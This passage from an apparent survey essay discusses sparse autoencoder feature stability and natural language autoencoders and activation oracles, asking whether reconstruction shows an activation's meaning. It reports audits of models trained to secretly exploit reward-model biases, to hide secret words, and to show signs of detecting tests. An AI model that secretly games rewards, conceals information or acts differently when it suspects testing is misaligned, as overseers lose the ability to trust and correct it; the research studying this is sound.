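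Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared features' causal roles directly in models that process images. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. Li also shuffled the encoder sides among a dictionary's features while leaving every decoder direction unchanged. Each feature still matched its counterpart perfectly by direction, but no pair passed, so this is an exact case of Mace's problem, in which whether two features count as the same vehicle depends on the measure of sameness.

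### A theory of atomic features

The most optimistic of these papers is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). It assumes that a model builds each activation from a few features in a very large dictionary of *atomic* features. It proves that, if these features combine freely enough, no other equally efficient dictionary describes every activation exactly. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

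They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Ordinary words like "tree" are worth keeping because they can be used in many combinations.

The theory predicts that larger dictionaries should keep the most common features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave an overlap of at most 15%.

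They also found that splitting can reverse. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less complete as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so some splitting may come from too strict a limit on active features.

These predictions could have failed, so they are evidence for the theory. However, the uniqueness proof assumes that activations are sums of a few discrete features, which a sceptic doubts. It also concerns the shortest description of activations, and a network's later layers may not use the parts that appear in that description.

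### One label for a hundred features

Even a stable feature needs a label, and labels are usually short. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts had used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, across many layers of both models.

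McCann measures, in bits, how uncertain we remain about which feature a label describes. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85. That is about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). The sample contains many closely related grammatical features, which probably makes shared labels more common than they would be in a random sample. McCann expects automatically written labels to be worse but did not test this.

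Researchers usually score a label by checking whether it predicts when a feature is active. The label "plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features. McCann proposes a harder test of whether a feature's label can distinguish the texts that activate that feature from those that activate only a similar one.

A feature with a coarse label can still have a determinate meaning. A librarian can shelve a hundred books under "French history" although each is about a particular period. Similarly, two features labelled "plural nouns" might differ in meaning, with one meaning *plural noun in an algebra text* and the other *plural noun that is the subject of a verb*. In their notes, the experts distinguish some "plural nouns" features by contexts like these. McCann's figure of seven is the number of features that a label might describe, not the number of meanings that a feature might have. Some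 features in different layers may even have the same meaning, just as two people can have the same belief.

Finer labels wouldn't guarantee determinate content either. Even if each of the 101 features had its own label, we might still not know whether one of them means *plural noun*, a property of a word, or *more than one thing*, a property of what the text describes. Testing the feature on "scissors", a plural noun for one object, and "flock", a singular noun for many animals, would help to show which.

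### Real parts or useful coordinates?

A realist can reply to Mace that features which recur across runs and have the same effects each time are as real as anything in science, and that failures to recur may be the autoencoder's fault. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. None of 200 autoencoders recovered all of them, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. In that case there was a right dictionary, and the method missed it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that older dictionary-learning methods often recover the same dictionary each time.

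This is a good answer to anyone who infers from unstable dictionaries that no dictionary is right, but a weaker argument that stable features are the network's own. Repeating a method with a new seed is like repeating a measurement with the same instrument, so a bias in the objective can recur in every run. If the objective penalizes using *blue square* less than using *blue* and *square* together, many runs may learn *blue square*. Mace's standard requires agreement between different methods. Causal effects alone don't settle the matter, because the features that Delisle and Tan studied had large effects for a reason that had more to do with the autoencoder than with the model.

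Paulo and Belrose prefer to regard a dictionary of features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", which makes it something like a coordinate system. We can locate the houses in a town by compass directions or by the lines of its streets, and the houses stay where they are. Which features count as real may then depend on the task. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 highly active features against artificial copies that had no link of their own to whether a film review was positive, and only 129 passed. The others may be useless for judging reviews but still matter for grammar.

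But some coordinate systems explain what happens in a town better than others. If people can travel only along the streets, the street grid explains their journeys better than north and east do. Similarly, if later layers respond to changes along one direction but not at right angles to it, that direction has a special status whatever researchers want to know. A direction that recurs across seeds, sizes and methods, and that later layers have been shown to use, would be a strong candidate for a vehicle. Lim and colleagues' results don't include that kind of causal evidence, and most of Li's pairs failed to provide it in at least one setting.

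None of this supports the much stronger claim that a network consists entirely of discrete, meaningful features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when directions overlap, several short combinations of them can produce the same activation. Researchers can retrain a model to make the combination unique, but this produces a different model. Some states, such as a counter that tracks how often a step has run, may also have a function but no meaning we could find in the text. Dennett has long argued that a system can follow a rule without any state that represents the rule. For example, a chess program might never move a knight illegally yet have no feature for how knights move.

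Egan's position becomes harder to hold if the choice of dictionary depends on our purposes, because she puts vehicles in her theory proper, which is supposed to contain the facts, and treats only content as a gloss on them. She could take the whole activation as the vehicle, since nobody disputes which numbers are in it. But the whole activation carries everything the model has registered at that point, so we could no longer say that it was wrong about the bridge and right about the rest.

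## Whether a description that rebuilds an activation states its meaning

A *verbaliser* is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. It can write several sentences about a whole activation, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary of directions first or limit themselves to a label like "plural nouns". They still need a way to tell whether the sentences are right. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), which announced a new kind of verbaliser, acknowledges that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if a second model can use it to rebuild the activation.

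### From an activation to words and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study, which is called the *target model*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. The target model reads a text, and researchers record its activation *h* at one token and one layer.
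2. The verbaliser receives *h* in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description *z*, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor *R*, a copy of the target model without its later layers, reads *z* but never receives *h*. It produces a list of numbers, *R*(*z*), as its estimate of *h*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

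loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns by moving its estimates closer to the real activations. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by making a description more likely if it led to a small error.

At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because a language model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore began with ordinary training on summaries. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it which features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's summary of those features from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

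The team report results as the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (loss ÷ average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

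In the best-known experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the team instead replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, although an older model did.

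The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of the couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

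### Training on questions with known answers

An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should adopt. Others asked whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before or after the activation. The researchers had the original texts, so they could reward correct answers directly.

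They then tested the oracles on kinds of question missing from the training data. In one test, other researchers had fine-tuned twenty models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internal states. The oracle received no activations from fine-tuned models during training, so it can't have learned the secrets then.

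Researchers test an oracle by comparing its answers with known ones, and a natural language autoencoder by checking whether its descriptions carry enough information to rebuild activations. The rebuilding check can be run on every activation, including those nobody knows anything about. Comparing answers tests whether they are true, but only where researchers already know the answer, and an oracle that does well on those questions may do badly on others. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up details when pressed for specifics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements on both problems from better training data.

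An oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes."

### If "dog" and "cat" changed places

Suppose that the verbaliser wrote "cat" wherever it now writes "dog" and "dog" wherever it now writes "cat", and that the reconstructor read the two words the other way round as well. Let σ be the operation that exchanges the two words in a text. The new verbaliser writes σ(*z*) instead of *z*, and the new reconstructor applies σ to whatever it reads before doing what the old one did. Its estimate is therefore:

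*R*(σ(σ(*z*))) = *R*(*z*)

Exchanging the words twice restores the original text, so each activation's estimate is unchanged, and so is the loss. This is the permutation argument applied to two words instead of a whole language. People read the descriptions as English, and in English the new verbaliser would be wrong about every dog, even if we could say that "cat" means *dog* in the new pair's private language. A good reconstruction would not give even "dog" its ordinary meaning if it were the only thing that could verify a description, as someone with the anti-realist reading of verificationism might propose.

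Several other things do keep the word in its ordinary sense. Both copies start from a model that learned from human writing to use "dog" for dogs. The reconstructor probably enters a dog-related state when it reads "dog", because the target model does so when it reads about dogs. Training on Claude's summaries then connects the word to activations from texts about dogs. The later training also includes a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after training on the summaries (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). For an activation from a text about dogs, "dog" presumably had a high probability after that training, so swapping it for another word would incur a large penalty.

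Penalizing bad English would not ensure that a description states an activation's meaning. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes a similar system, built independently, with a penalty that compares the description with what the original model would write without the activation. This discourages gibberish, but it does not rule out describing a story about a dog as "a story about a cat", which is equally good English.

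The reconstruction error helps keep the two models' use of words stable. If only one model changed its use of "dog", the error would rise, so both would have to change together. But once both models had a swapped convention, the error would keep it in place just as well, much as drivers have a reason to stay on whichever side of the road everyone else uses. The words get their ordinary meanings from the people who wrote the training texts, partly through Claude.

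Researchers can test whether the words in a description have kept their ordinary meanings by rewording it and checking whether it still rebuilds the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstruction score fell only a little. A simple swap, such as using "cat" to mean *dog*, would probably have failed this test. A translator would turn "cat" into "chat", and a reconstructor that had learned only to read "cat" as *dog* would have no reason to read "chat" that way too. A swap that also covered "chat", "feline", "purring" and every other related word would pass, but nothing in the training would lead the models to adopt one. Private codes can arise in other systems, however. In early runs without the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text that improved the score, and *Train the Model, Not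 the Reader* (2026) found models that passed a reconstruction test by using private codes.

Zhang and Turner (2026) have come closest to trying the swap, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained two autoencoders on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. One began with ordinary summaries from Claude, and the other with statements that Claude had been told to make related to the text but false. They later used another Claude model to judge how many of the verbalisers' claims were true of the text.

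| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder became almost as good at rebuilding activations, although nearly everything it wrote was false. Training on the reconstruction error did remove useless material. When Zhang and Turner added a call for the destruction of Carthage to the end of every summary, the verbaliser soon stopped repeating it, because a sentence that is always the same carries no information about the activation. A false statement that varies with the text does carry information, so removing it would do little to reduce the error.

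The result is harder to interpret than a swap would be, because even when Claude was making things up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder that began with only the last paragraph of the ordinary summaries, the one about the final token, reached a reconstruction score of 0.67. The verbalisers in this experiment were also unusually poor. Zhang and Turner report that Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 made plausible claims 64% of the time about the theme of the text and 24% of the time about details, although its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

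### Picking out an activation and explaining it

A description can be useful to the reconstructor and still be false, even if every word has its ordinary meaning. This is Šekrst and Geld's main objection. They imagine a verbaliser describing an activation as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation. If so, the second part could say instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction might be no worse. The first part identifies the activation. The second tries to explain what the activation does, but it lowers the reconstruction error only if its wording happens to move the estimate closer to the real activation.

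Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that a description's truth helps reconstruction. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims on a related subject also helped more than unrelated ones. We would expect this if claims closer to the subject improve reconstruction more, and true claims are closer on average. They also point out that all these claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that a model is planning or hiding something.

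Chalnev had already found the same problem. He had his verbaliser describe 1,000 activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B, then compared the activations rebuilt from the descriptions with the originals. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to its own original than to any of the other 999. He concluded that this "mostly confirms that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

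Simple probes were better than Chalnev's descriptions at reading particular facts from the activations. Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the probes beat the descriptions at classification. At the end of an arithmetic problem like "4 * 7 =", the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10 or 12 whatever the answer was, yet on problems of medium difficulty a linear probe could read the answer's first digit every time. So when a description omits a fact, we can't infer that the activation lacks it. Chalnev recommends a probe to anyone who knows in advance what they want to ask.

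Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it truly, using one of the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. He had the reconstructor rebuild an activation from each of two descriptions and checked which result was closer to the real one. The right description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. He then compared it with versions that changed a single claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The right description gave the closer match in 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The sample was only 35 conversations, and the result is compatible with guessing.

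The sizes of the errors show why. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. A false claim of this kind increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The judge was therefore more sensitive to a true description in new words than to a false one in nearly the same words. But even the rewording had a small effect compared with the difference between two conversations, so Denamganaï concludes that the two models had not developed a private dialect.

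His experiment assumes that the verbaliser's own description is true and the edited one false, a weakness he partly acknowledges. Zhang and Turner found that most claims made by autoencoders they trained for a closely related model were false. If the conversation had nothing to do with trademarks or copyright, both descriptions were wrong, and a perfect judge would have had no reason to prefer either. The figure for fair comparisons could therefore be higher than 60.2%.

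*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence that better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. Early in training, the descriptions became more informative on every test. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written or which technique a model might have used on a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing also added a short final phase of training in which another model checked the descriptions against the text and rewarded true claims. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. The reward tests whether the verbaliser's claims are true, which reconstruction does not, but it works only for claims that can be checked against the text.

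### Do verbalisers reveal more than the text?

A verbaliser might simply infer what the model has been reading and summarise it, which researchers call *text inversion*. The description would then be accurate, but we would learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn by reading the prompt. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin found that the released autoencoders act largely as summarisers, and Millicent Li and colleagues found that a reader given only the text could pass the usual tests for verbalisers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion.

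The verbaliser can also draw its own conclusions. Chalnev gives the example of a model halfway through a calculation. If the verbaliser can recover the question from the activation, it may solve the problem itself and report an answer the model hasn't reached.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal information that a model has encoded but can't report. They had Qwen3-8B judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text for almost every phrasing of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text already contained the information, and the descriptions made it easier for a weaker model to use. Such descriptions could still help a person supervise a model that detects more than they do.

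Better evidence comes from cases where the text doesn't contain the answer, such as the models with secret words. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies and then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but a name alone doesn't reveal a person's favourite food. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an otherwise critical blog post, reports that when researchers pushed a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing, while a language model that read the same writing did not detect it.

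*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of activations that no text had produced. The researchers took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Over thousands of such analogies in four models, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the word whose activation had been subtracted. They couldn't have been summaries of the input, because there was none. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the two added words (here "king" and "woman") named the expected word even more often, which counts against the possibility that the verbaliser recognised those words and completed the analogy itself.

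### The case from audits and edits

Defenders of natural language autoencoders can accept most of this, because they don't rely on reconstruction alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend that researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions, treat them as hypotheses, and test them by other means. This has led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian came up in the descriptions long before the model wrote any, so the team suspected that some of its training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and when they looked for such examples, they found them.

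In another case, the team rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, supported this.

Anthropic also tested the descriptions on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training included invented research about the biases of reward models, which are systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit those biases secretly. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

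The verbaliser in this test began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its mentions of the invented research might have come from what it had already learned rather than from the activation. But when the team trained a verbaliser on a later layer of the same model, its descriptions didn't mention reward models, though they did mention particular biases. This suggests that the activation affected the descriptions. The secret-word experiments avoid the problem, because Karvonen's oracles and Blasi Núñez's verbalisers came from models that had never learned the secrets.

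The edits are the defenders' strongest evidence, because they test what an activation does. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" might only have made the model more likely to write the word "mouse", but a second experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't mention any number the model could repeat. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also revealed that even ones were rewarded, and it almost always chose an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. However, the setup was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

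Šekrst and Geld accept that edits like these provide evidence, but they say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They also doubt Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' claim that the second experiment reveals a belief about rewards. The state might instead represent the instructions, or be a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, and either would respond to the edit in the same way. They propose that researchers separate the parts of a description that identify an activation from the parts that explain it, and mark the explanations as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

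The disagreement matters most when descriptions suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made test prompts more realistic and pushed activations towards or away from awareness of testing. The signs generally changed as they expected, which is good evidence that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state with the content *this prompt looks artificial* would have behaved the same way as one with the content *I am being tested*. To separate the two, researchers would need artificial-looking prompts that come with strong evidence that they are real, and tests that look entirely natural.

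The same difficulty arises with an activation that a verbaliser might well describe as "text about the Golden Gate Bridge". This wording doesn't show that the activation means the text rather than the bridge, because the verbaliser learned from summaries that Claude wrote in answer to a question about the features of a text. It therefore learned to talk about texts whatever the activations meant. If Claude had described what the texts were about, the verbaliser would probably have written "the Golden Gate Bridge" instead, and the reconstructor could have learned to rebuild the activation equally well from either description.
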